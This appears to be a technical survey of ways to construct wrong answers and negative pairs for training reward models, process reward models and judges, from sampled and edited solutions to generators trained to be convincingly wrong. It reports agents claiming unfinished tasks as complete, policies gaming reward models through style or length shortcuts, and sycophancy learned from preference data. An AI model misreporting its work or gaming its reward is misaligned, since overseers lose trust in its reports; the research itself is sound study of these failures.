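The reward model can already recognise many of the remaining failures. In collecting their 2023 step labels, Lightman and colleagues instead looked for "convincing" wrong solutions, which their current process reward model scored highly. Unless the answer check was mistaken, the model had misjudged at least one step in each.

They collected about 95% of their labels this way, in ten rounds. In each round, a fixed language model wrote many solutions to each problem, the process reward model ranked them, and people labelled the highest-ranked wrong ones. The researchers then retrained the process reward model on all the labels so far. Only 13% of the solutions in these rounds had a correct final answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. A typical solution was therefore mostly sound but contained an error.

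Repeating the collection without this selection would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the benefit of selection in a simulation. A small process reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers filled 80% of each new training set with the wrong solutions that this model rated highest, and the other 20% with the highest-rated remaining solutions, right or wrong. Their large process reward model supplied the step labels in place of people. They estimated that random sampling would need about 2.6 times as many solutions to train an equally good model.

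That figure doesn't account for human labelling mistakes, which may be more common on convincing errors than on obvious ones, because the simulation used no human labellers. The largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety. When they retrained the selecting model between rounds of the simulation, training became unstable and the results were no better.

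Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid human step labels. A common method is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model continues a solution several times from a given step and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this method because a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step. It introduces TIPS, which trains a model to reason about a solution before judging the final answer, and rewards only that judgement. The model still got better at checking individual steps. This kind of training needs no step labels, but it does need wrong solutions for the model to judge.

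### Taking the best and the worst

Lightman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could pick errors that their model couldn't recognise. For prompts without an answer key, such as requests for summaries or advice, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used a preference model as the judge in *West-of-N*. They trained it on half of a human preference dataset, then sampled 64 answers to each remaining prompt from the policy. The preference model compared the answers in a tournament, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a new reward model on equal parts of human pairs and sampled pairs.

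The results below are for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the summary each reward model picked as the best of 64 beat an ordinary summary by the same policy. A separate model, trained on held-out human preferences, judged these comparisons.

| Training data | Agreement with human preferences | Win rate of the selected summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
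| Plus pairs of two sampled summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best summary against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best summary against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two summaries per prompt, the judge has to label every pair, including the close ones, and its mistakes end up in the training data. The best and worst of 64 summaries usually differ enough for the judge to label them correctly. Pace and colleagues proved that if the judge's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then as the number of answers grows, the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 90% when ε is 0.05.

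The proof assumes that, for some pair of possible answers, one is certain to be preferred over the other. It also requires ε to cover the judge's worst mistake, which could be large. A search through many answers is likely to find the ones that the judge badly misrates. Pace and colleagues raise this risk, but they saw no decline with up to 64 answers.

The wide gap that makes the labels more reliable also makes the wrong answers easy to recognize. Among the sixteen coat answers, the worst is probably the one that repeats a sentence, so the 76 solution would never enter the training data. Pace and colleagues found that dropping the pairs whose answers the policy was least likely to generate helped the reward model select better summaries. This filter probably removes some garbled text, but it may keep the repetition, because language models often give repeated sentences a high probability.

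The gains seem to come partly from using the policy's own answers. Adding West-of-N pairs raised agreement with human preferences by up to 2.3 points, while doubling the human data typically adds about 1 point. Many of the human-labelled pairs contained answers that the policy was very unlikely to write. After training the policy further, Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure with its new answers. The gains in agreement on the old human pairs shrank, but the reward model became better at choosing among the policy's answers.

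None of this measures whether the reward model learned to recognise factual or logical errors. The judge's shortcuts also pass into the new data. If the judge scores long summaries higher, the best of 64 will tend to be long and the worst short.

### Wrong final answers for scoring steps

Wrong answers sampled from a model can also help to label steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, published in April 2026, introduces a method that scores a step by how much it moves a language model toward the right final answer and away from wrong ones:

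score = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average of [log p(W | q, s) − log p(W | q)]

Here q is the question, s is the step, A is the right answer, and the average is over several wrong answers W. Suppose the model starts with a 50% probability for 72 and 20% for 76, and 76 is the only wrong answer used. The step "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60" changes these probabilities to 80% and 5%, so its score is 0.47 + 1.39 = 1.86. The "net change of −5%" step changes them to 10% and 80%, so its score is −1.61 − 1.39 = −3.00.

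The method samples four wrong final answers per question from the model, so they are answers the model could plausibly give. On an easy question this could take a very long time, because a model that is right 99% of the time would need about 400 samples to produce four mistakes. In such cases the method falls back on edited answers, which the model may be much less likely to give than its own mistakes.

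The researchers used these scores to train process reward models and compared them with models trained on Monte Carlo labels. Labelling took 84% less time, and the overall score on PRMBench, a test of step-level error detection, rose from 38.8 to 58.8. The score-based labels for the earliest steps were noisy because the model was still very uncertain about the answer. Combining the two kinds of label took longer but raised the PRMBench score slightly, to 60.7.

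### False successes in computer use

An AI agent that operates a computer can fail without making a mistake, for example when a website blocks it. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had to separate these failures from those caused by the agent's mistakes when they trained models to judge whether an agent had completed its task. The judge reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, along with some screenshots, and classifies each record as a success or failure rather than comparing pairs.

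A run that ends at a CAPTCHA would be a poor negative example, because a judge could learn to look for CAPTCHAs. When Sun and colleagues collected runs on the web, a program checked every page for CAPTCHAs, login walls, access-denied pages and rate limits. A blocked run stayed in the data only if the agent found a way around the block. Several strong AI models then judged each run, and the researchers kept the roughly 85% on which the models nearly all agreed. Filtering by agreement removes many doubtful labels but probably also some of the subtlest failures.

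The most useful negatives were false successes, runs in which the agent says it has finished when it hasn't. In a test of 27 existing judges, two-thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as complete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made less than half a point of difference.

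To find more of these cases, Sun and colleagues trained a judge on 96,600 sampled judgements, then looked for runs where its most likely verdict was wrong but some of its sampled verdicts were right. They used the resulting 3,100 or so runs, mostly false successes, for a short stage of reinforcement learning. Like Lightman's selection, this search targets cases the current model misjudges, but it leaves out runs the model never judges correctly, where the label may be wrong or the task may be too hard for the model.

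They tested the judges on 284 difficult runs, most of which had divided the human annotators. For the smaller of their two judges, which has 9 billion parameters, the results were:

| | Before training | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures detected | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Successes accepted | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Average of the two | 55.9% | 61.9% |

The judge now detects four times as many failures but also rejects far more successful runs. It has therefore mostly become stricter and, to a lesser extent, better at telling success from failure. Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the reinforcement learning stage, which changed the kind of errors the judge made more than their number.

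### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Developers can skip the checking by taking every chosen answer from a stronger model and every rejected answer from a weaker one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open language model, with DPO on several sets of such pairs. The table lists the model's average score on eleven benchmarks.

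| Preference data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 data used answers from several models, the largest with at least 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated the answers at a cost of about $10,000. The best of the cheap datasets matched it using answers from two small models and no ratings.

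Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, but larger gaps made little further difference. Two pairings left the policy worse than before training. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from a 14B or 32B model. During training, the policy became less likely to write either the chosen or the rejected answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

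They also proved that the method can work in a simple case, logistic regression. Each model is treated as a direction, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. If the stronger teacher has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true direction and the weaker one 0.1, subtracting the weaker direction from the stronger one leaves a vector whose component along the true direction is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Because that component is positive, moving along the vector can improve a student whose own similarity is 0.7, even though both teachers are poor.

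The vector also contains the difference between the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, this difference is nearly perpendicular to the student's errors for most pairs of teachers, so it does little harm if training stops early enough. Real language models often share training data and tendencies, so their errors may be more aligned than the proof allows.

Developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, used the idea at a larger scale. According to the *Olmo 3* (2025) report, further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse. They then paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones and trained on the pairs with DPO, which improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. The Interconnects blog post *Olmo 3* says the worse answers came from Qwen3 0.6B. Slides from RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe a variant in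 which the developers added weak models to the pool, a judge rated the pool's answers, and the worst answer became the rejected one.

### When the author predicts the label

In the Qwen pairs, the 3B model wrote every chosen answer and the 1.5B model wrote every rejected one. A reward model trained on them could therefore learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of whether it is correct, the shortcut that the PRISM experiments pointed to. In reinforcement learning, a policy could then raise its score by imitating the larger model's style without getting more answers right.

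The danger may be smaller with DPO, because a DPO policy doesn't have to rank answers after training. If it learns to write less like a 1.5B model, it will drop some of that model's mistakes, and many of the other habits it drops may not matter. Geng and colleagues have some evidence for this. When GPT-4o relabelled their best dataset, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, so which model wrote an answer no longer predicted every label. The policy's average score barely changed, from 63.4 to 62.9. It would probably have changed more if the link between model and label had been either essential to the training or very harmful.

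But DPO can still amplify a difference unrelated to quality. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. The model wrote about six headings per answer before training and 81 afterwards, turning nearly every word into a heading. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a less visible case, in which a policy picked up a tendency to agree with users from pairs that had nothing to do with agreement.

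The benefits of stronger-over-weaker pairs also vary. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), average benchmark results with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B rose by 1.6% in one setting and fell by 1.0% in another. The researchers also built datasets with several models on each side, to make it harder to recognise which model wrote an answer. In one, three models wrote the chosen answers and three others wrote the rejected ones. This makes any single model's quirks less useful for predicting labels, but a reward model that learned to recognise all six models could still predict every label.

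A more reliable fix is to draw both answers in a pair from the same model and use a check to decide which one to reject. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of prompts correctly and a weak one 40%, and a developer samples equally from both. The table gives the accuracy of a rule that picks the strong model's answer and guesses when both answers come from the same model.

| Pairing method | Accuracy of the authorship rule |
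| --- | --- |
| Strong model's answer over weak model's, unchecked | 100% |
| Right answer over wrong answer, drawn at random from both models | 71% |
| Right answer over wrong answer, both from the same model | 50% |

Even if the developer checks the answers, mixing them freely lets the reward model use an answer's source as a clue, because the strong model still writes two-thirds of the right answers and only a quarter of the wrong ones. Pairing right and wrong answers from the same model removes this clue completely, and using several models still adds variety to the errors. But a strong model makes few mistakes, so the developer has to sample many answers or use harder prompts.

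Two answers by the same model can still differ in ways that reveal the label. In the OSReward benchmark, failed runs were much longer than successful ones, partly because an agent that gets stuck keeps trying. Developers should therefore compare lengths and search for surface patterns again after making the pairs.

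## Wrong answers made by editing an answer or changing the question

Even when one model writes both answers in a pair, they can differ in length, layout and method as well as in correctness. A developer can avoid most of these differences by starting from a finished answer and changing only what makes it right or wrong. On the coat question, one small mistake in the 72 solution is enough:

- Original: "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. A 20% tax on 60 is 12. The final price is 72."
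- Damaged: "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. A 20% tax on 80 is 16. The final price is 76."

The damaged solution calculates tax on the full price instead of the reduced one. It has the same word count, tone and subject as the original, so the mistake is almost the only thing a reward model can use to tell them apart.

The mistake has to carry through to the final answer. If a developer changed only "12" to "16", the answer would still end at 72, and a check of the final number would count it as correct.

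### Damaging a good answer

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used edits like this to train reward models. Their method, Crome, starts from ordinary preference pairs. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites the better answer to make it worse on one attribute, and the weaker answer to make it better on one. Each rewritten answer forms a new pair with its original.

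The damaged coat solution is an example of the first kind of rewrite. For the second kind, the smallest repair to the 76 solution is to correct its percentage: "Taking 25% off and adding 20% is a net change of −10%. 10% of 80 is 8. The final price is 72." This is correct because 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

A rewrite can change more than the chosen attribute. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add ties, which they make by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Both coat solutions are useless as answers to "What is the capital of Peru?", so neither should score higher. With d as the reward margin, the loss on a tie is

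loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the scores together. If the reward model has learned to prefer longer rewrites, the ties penalize that preference, but only if the model also applies it to irrelevant answers. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues drop the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly.

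The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models that were built on Gemma-2-9B-IT and used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The RRM column is for the method that reuses answers from other prompts.

| Category | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
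| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's biggest advantage was on Safety, while RRM did better on Chat Hard. RRM also raised accuracy on Reasoning here, although it had lowered it in the original RRM experiments. The earlier drop may have come from the training data, because RRM still raised Reasoning accuracy when Srivastava and colleagues used the original setup, a pairwise ranking model trained from the same Gemma model.

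The gains depend partly on which model writes the edits. With pairwise ranking models, Crome's average was 5.3 points above RRM's when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them and 2.6 points above when the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT did.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried several kinds of ties, and every version with ties beat the version without them on both RewardBench and reWordBench, which rewords RewardBench's examples without changing their meaning. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, while RRM's fell 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead came from judging the original examples better.

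Srivastava and colleagues also proved, for a simplified regression model, that the error in the learned weights grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing an answer's quality never changes its surface features. Real rewrites do change them, which is why the method needs ties.

Agent transcripts are harder to edit than short answers. They contain tool calls, the tools' outputs and the agent's messages, and a change to one part can contradict another. *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes two kinds of edit for its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench:

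- **Rule-based edits** follow templates, such as dropping a constraint, miscalculating a budget, swapping an item for a similar one or repeating a failed tool call. If an agent had to look up the coat and work out its price, dropping a constraint could mean leaving out the tax and reporting 60.
- **Minimal edits** start from a highly rated transcript. A language model introduces one fault into the agent's messages and leaves the tool calls and outputs alone. The agent might look up the coat correctly, for example, and then tell the user that 20% of 60 is 15.

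About 8% of the benchmark's transcripts were edited using rules, 22% were edited in other ways, and 70% are unedited runs. The researchers discard an edited transcript if it accidentally contradicts a tool's output, changes the user's request, or has a length or format that gives it away. In six of the benchmark's seven parts, the average lengths of chosen and rejected transcripts are within about 5% of each other. In the safety part, rejected transcripts average 2,233 tokens and chosen ones 1,219, so a preference for short transcripts might work well there.

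The researchers tested several judges and reward models, the best of which ranked 70.0% of the pairs correctly. They didn't train a reward model on the pairs, so their results can't show whether one would learn to recognise the edits.

People can also insert mistakes by hand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had people add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They used this data to train CriticGPT, a model that writes criticism of code. Someone who changes the coat solution to charge 25% tax knows which sentence a critique should mention, so the critique is easy to check. But inserting bugs by hand is slow, and the bugs people invent may differ from the ones language models produce.

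### Repairing a weak answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) edits answers only to improve them. In its method, CLAIR, a stronger model improves an answer from the policy being trained, making as few changes as possible. The policy's answer becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one. On the coat question, the policy might write the 76 solution and the stronger model might change −5% to −10%.

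As with sampled answers, the rejected responses contain the policy's own mistakes, whereas damaged answers contain whatever mistakes the editor chose to make.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4-turbo as the stronger model. They measured how similar the answers in each pair were by the share of tokens that appear in both and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

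| How the pairs were made | Shared tokens | Character edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Two answers by the policy, ranked by a judge | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Two answers by other models, ranked by a judge | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| New answer by the stronger model over the policy's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs were the most similar by both shared tokens and character edits, but two answers by the same model shared nearly as many tokens. A revision with 1,108 character edits also changes far more than one number.

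One of their published examples shows where the extra changes come from. The prompt is about a table of restaurants, three of which are in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one sentence and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrected the first number but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had asked it to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so the remark followed its instructions. A reward model could learn from this pair to reward such remarks.

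They used the data to train policies, not reward models. The best policy was trained on CLAIR's data with a method related to DPO that specifies whether the probability of each answer should rise or fall. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, it scored 7.65% higher than the original Llama model, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. CLAIR's data also gave better results than the dataset that paired the policy's answers with new ones by the stronger model. The stronger model wrote every chosen answer in both datasets, so CLAIR's advantage can't come just from imitating a better model.

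But authorship still predicts every label in CLAIR's data, as it does in pairs from a stronger and a weaker model.

### Answering a slightly different question

An answer with no mistakes can still be wrong if it answers a different question. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, asked a language model to answer an instruction, then to write a "highly relevant but not semantically identical" instruction and answer that as well as it could. They used the second answer as the rejected response to the first instruction.

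In the coat example, the new question might replace the tax with a further 20% discount. The rejected answer would be: "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. A further 20% off 60 is 12. The final price is 48." This answer has correct arithmetic but answers a different question. It is much closer to the original question than RRM's borrowed answers, most of which are off topic.

Some small changes to a question leave the answer the same. If the shop adds the tax first and then takes off the discount, the price goes from 80 to 96 and then to 72. A correct answer to this version would also be correct for the original, so marking it as rejected would mislabel it.

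Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge, a language model that reasons about two answers in writing and then names the better one. They started with about 20,600 reasoning prompts from real conversations. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgements from the current judge, kept one that agreed with the label and trained on it. If none agreed, they dropped the pair. They repeated this for five rounds, using the newly trained judge each time.

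This filter removes few mislabelled pairs. A judge that guesses at random has a more than 99.99% chance of agreeing with the label at least once in 15 attempts. A judge that agrees with the wrong label only 10% of the time will still do so at least once for 79% of mislabelled pairs. The judge will then train on reasoning that supports the wrong label.

The table compares their judge, built on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with one that they trained from the same starting point on human preference labels.

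| RewardBench category | Before training | Modified instructions | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| Safety | 69.2% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | 78.5% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Overall | 75.4% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

Although all the training prompts were reasoning problems, the Chat Hard score improved by 25 points and the Reasoning score by only 2.5. This fits the way the wrong answers were made, because a judge can reject the 48 solution by noticing that it never mentions tax, without checking any arithmetic.

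Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a judge for one round on sampled solutions to school maths problems, with correct solutions as the chosen answers and incorrect ones as the rejected answers. Its Reasoning score rose to 83.0%, while its Chat Hard score stayed at 58.8%. One round on the modified instructions gave 81.6% on Reasoning and 70.6% on Chat Hard. The prompts also differed, so the wrong answers may not explain the whole difference, but each kind of wrong answer seems to have improved the skill needed to reject it.

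The Chat Hard result may also overstate the benefit, because in some of that category's LLMBar pairs the wrong answer is likewise a reply to a slightly different instruction. On MT-Bench, agreement with human judgements rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

Changing the instruction worked better than asking for a bad answer. RewardBench accuracy was 83.8% with modified instructions and 80.7% when Wang and colleagues asked the language model to write a bad response to the original instruction. A model asked for a bad answer may write something obviously bad, but it will usually write something presentable when it tries to answer a related question well.

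Later judge models from Meta, including EvalPlanner and J1 (both 2025), were trained on wrong answers made by modifying the instruction for general chat prompts and by sampling incorrect solutions for maths problems. This division makes sense because a maths judge needs training on bad reasoning as well as irrelevant reasoning.

### Making the second answer better or worse on named aspects

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose what to change. The model first writes one answer. The developer then picks a label, which determines whether the second answer should be better or worse. The model receives the first answer and a list of aspects, such as accuracy, coherence and coverage, then chooses a few of them and writes a second answer that is better or worse on those.

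In one example, the task is to summarise a Reddit post about a tow-truck company. According to the better summary, the writer's parents had called the roadside service AAA and were waiting for it when a policeman told them to move the car. The worse summary leaves this out but repeats most of the rest word for word.

Because the label comes first, no judge has to compare the finished answers. Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which deliberate changes reduce labelling mistakes but produce answers the policy might never write, so the training data differs from what the reward model will later score. They tested the method, RMBoost, on three datasets and four base models, with PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 writing the answers. Its reward models predicted preferences more accurately than models trained on other kinds of synthetic data, and policies trained with RMBoost won more comparisons.

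The list of aspects can produce mislabelled negatives when the reward model is meant to learn correctness. For example, if the language model chooses to make the 72 solution less complete, it might write only "The final price is 72," which is a worse explanation but still correct. A developer who wants correctness should restrict the list to accuracy and check the result.

The tow-truck example also contains a clue to the label, because the worse summary is shorter. If the language model usually makes answers worse by removing content and better by adding it, length will predict the label whichever answer comes first.

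### Moving a correct step to the wrong place

Process reward models score single steps, so a wrong step can be created without writing or editing any text. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* introduces PRISM, a method that uses a later step from a solution as the rejected next step at an earlier point, a technique called temporal lookahead. This PRISM is unrelated to the conversation dataset and the shortcut penalty of the same name.

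At the start of the coat problem, the chosen step could be "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60" and the rejected one "A 20% tax on 60 is 12". The rejected step is true and belongs to the same solution, but it uses the 60 before any step has shown where it comes from.

The researchers preferred these negatives to steps from other problems, which are often irrelevant. They also rejected artificial errors, because edits can leave superficial signs that a model could exploit. Having a model write deceptive steps would avoid some of these problems but would require more computation, filtering or human checking.

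They began with about 26,000 pairs drawn from the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. Temporal lookahead increased this to about 220,000 without any new labels. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model, on these pairs in order of difficulty, leaving out those that the model ranked incorrectly.

The next table shows how often each version accepted wrong steps and rejected correct ones on PRMBench. The last column is the benchmark's overall score.

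| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Human-labelled pairs, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Lookahead data, each step labelled separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Lookahead pairs, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The lookahead data helped little when the model learned to label each step separately, so the benefit came from combining the new steps with pairwise training. The final model accepted far fewer wrong steps but rejected three times as many correct ones.

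The researchers argue that this is a good exchange. In best-of-N sampling, rejecting some correct answers only means that more samples are needed, whereas accepting wrong answers puts a permanent limit on accuracy. If a fraction p of the answers are correct and the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction α of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of samples grows. But if the scorer makes both kinds of error, rejecting correct answers lowers this limit too, because wrong answers then make up more of the accepted set. Suppose that half the answers are correct and that the step-level error rates in the table also applied to whole answers. The limit would rise from 58% for the original model to 65% for the final one. It would be 68% if the final model accepted every correct answer.

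The results outside PRMBench were mixed. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the main score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on school maths but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. The researchers also used each model separately as the reward in training a small policy. With the new model instead of the original, the policy's accuracy was higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (42.5% against 31.2%), but lower on olympiad problems (4.0% against 5.0%).

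Temporal lookahead leaves no signs of editing, but it allows another shortcut. In every lookahead pair, the chosen step comes from an earlier point in the solution than the rejected one. A model could therefore separate all these pairs by preferring the step that looks earlier, and give low scores to phrases such as "The final price is". The human-labelled pairs don't reward this rule, but they make up only about an eighth of the full set. The rule might explain some of the increase in rejected correct steps, though the researchers didn't test for it. Some steps that skip ahead are also acceptable, since a person who is good at percentages could write "The final price is 72" straight away.

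### Keeping the edits from giving away the label

Edited answers often carry signs of editing, such as a change of vocabulary halfway through or a sentence that no longer fits the sentences around it. If developers edit only the rejected answers, these signs predict which answer was rejected. CLAIR edits only the chosen answers, so the signs predict which answer was chosen.

Suppose signs of editing replace polish in the two-weight model, and again differ three times as much as correctness does. When the margin on the training pairs reaches 2.0, only 0.2 of it comes from correctness. The policy's own wrong answers have no signs of editing, so the margin between its right and wrong answers is just 0.2. The model therefore gives the right answer a 55% chance of winning, compared with 88% for the chosen answers in training.

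The first countermeasure is to use edited answers as both chosen and rejected answers. If the edited answer is the chosen one in half the pairs, signs of editing appear equally often in right and wrong answers, so the reward model's weight on them stays at zero. Crome and RMBoost can both produce such data. Filtering can change the proportions, so a developer should count the two kinds of pair again just before training.

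Improving some answers and damaging others isn't enough if the two kinds of edit look different. GPT-4-turbo improved the restaurant answer by adding praise, and the language model in the RMBoost example damaged a summary by cutting it. A reward model trained on both kinds of edit would still learn to prefer longer answers. Neutral edits, which change an answer's wording but not its correctness, help with this. The edited copy and the original are labelled a tie.

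| Starting answer | Edit | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 solution | Charge the tax on 80 instead of 60 | Original is better |
| 76 solution | Change −5% to −10% and correct the result | Edited version is better |
| 72 solution | Replace "leaves" with "gives" | Tie |
| 76 solution | Replace "The final price is" with "The coat costs" | Tie |

Srivastava and colleagues tried two kinds of neutral edit, paraphrasing an answer and changing the content of the rejected answer to match the chosen one. They warn that either can accidentally change the answer's quality. The second kind gave the best results on reWordBench, but pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie did better on RewardBench and requires no rewriting.

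One model can also rewrite both answers in every pair with the same instructions, so that they share vocabulary and rhythm even when different models wrote the originals. But the rewriting model might correct the mistake. For code, Xin avoided this by changing only variable names and formatting. For the coat question, a program can confirm that the rewritten wrong answer still ends at 76. If the edit that introduced the mistake also made two sentences contradict each other, rewriting won't hide the contradiction.

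The errors need to vary. If every edited solution charges tax on the full price, a reward model can learn to check for that one mistake and still accept the solution that answers 76, which makes a different one. A single rule is less useful to the reward model when several models do the editing, the errors are placed in different steps, and sampled mistakes are mixed in.

After training, a developer can compare the reward model's accuracy on edited wrong answers with its accuracy on wrong answers that the policy wrote unaided. If the model does much better on the edited ones, it has learned to detect either signs of editing or the mistakes that the editor tends to make. The developer can test which by making edits that don't affect correctness. For example, if replacing "leaves" with "gives" lowers the score of the 72 solution, the model is reacting to the editing.

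## Models trained to write convincing wrong answers

Asking a capable language model for a convincing wrong answer is easier than editing mistakes into an answer, because the model chooses the mistakes. *Cooper* (2025), which trains a policy and a reward model together, uses such a prompt for maths problems. The prompt includes a correct solution and asks for a "completely incorrect and misleading response" of similar length, with wrong reasoning throughout.

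These instructions conflict. The 76 solution is convincing because only its first sentence contains a mistake. A solution with wrong reasoning throughout would be easier to recognise as wrong.

Di, Han and colleagues argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that the difficulty goes deeper than the wording of the prompt. A model that reasons well tends to arrive at the right answer, and forcing it to miss often breaks the logic where a reward model can see it. On the coat question, the two failures might look like this:

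- **Drifting to the right answer:** "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. Adding 20% tax brings the final price to 72."
- **Breaking visibly:** "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. A 20% tax on 60 is 12. The final price is 81."

The answer that ended at 72 is correct, so it becomes a mislabelled negative if nobody checks it. A reward model can reject the answer that ended at 81 by checking the addition, since 60 and 12 don't make 81. Di and colleagues didn't measure how often either failure happens. But Wang and colleagues' judge learned less from bad answers written on request than from real attempts to answer a modified question.

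### A reward for being wrong

Di and colleagues instead trained a generator whose only job is to write wrong answers. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and used reinforcement learning with the usual goal reversed. The reward for an answer is

- 1 + 0.5m + 0.5c if it is well formatted and wrong
- 0.5c if it is well formatted and right
- −1 if it is badly formatted

Here m is the score from a reward model, rescaled from 0 to 1. For c, a language model rates the answer from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: whether the reasoning is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, whether the answer follows instructions, and whether it avoids repetition. c is the sum of these ratings divided by 12.

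The table applies the formula to some answers to the coat question, with assumed scores.

| Answer | m | c | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 76 solution | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.85 |
| The solution that adds 60 and 12 to get 81 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| The 72 solution | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "76", with no working | – | – | −1 |
| Working with no final answer | – | – | −1 |

The generator writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The generator can therefore keep improving even when all eight answers are wrong, because the more convincing ones still get higher rewards.

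Without the format term, the generator could earn at least 1 by leaving out the final answer, because a program that can't find one counts the response as wrong. Five rules check that the reasoning and the final answer are both present and in the right places, and a language model checks that the response contains real calculations.

Di and colleagues also changed the reward model, because the ordinary loss constrains only the difference between two scores, while the generator's reward uses single scores. They added a penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which keeps the scores centred on zero. They also capped the scores at ±3.5 and rounded them to one of eleven values, so that the generator wouldn't be rewarded for tiny, meaningless increases.

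To find out which parts of the reward mattered, they removed one part at a time and used the resulting negatives to train a policy, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO.

| Negatives used for DPO | Average on five maths tests | Average on two science tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | 33.3% | 57.9% |
| Full reward | 34.5% | 61.8% |
| No check that the answer is wrong | 27.0% | 49.8% |
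| No format term | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| No reward model score | 32.3% | 59.4% |
| Reward model score without rounding | 32.3% | 59.4% |

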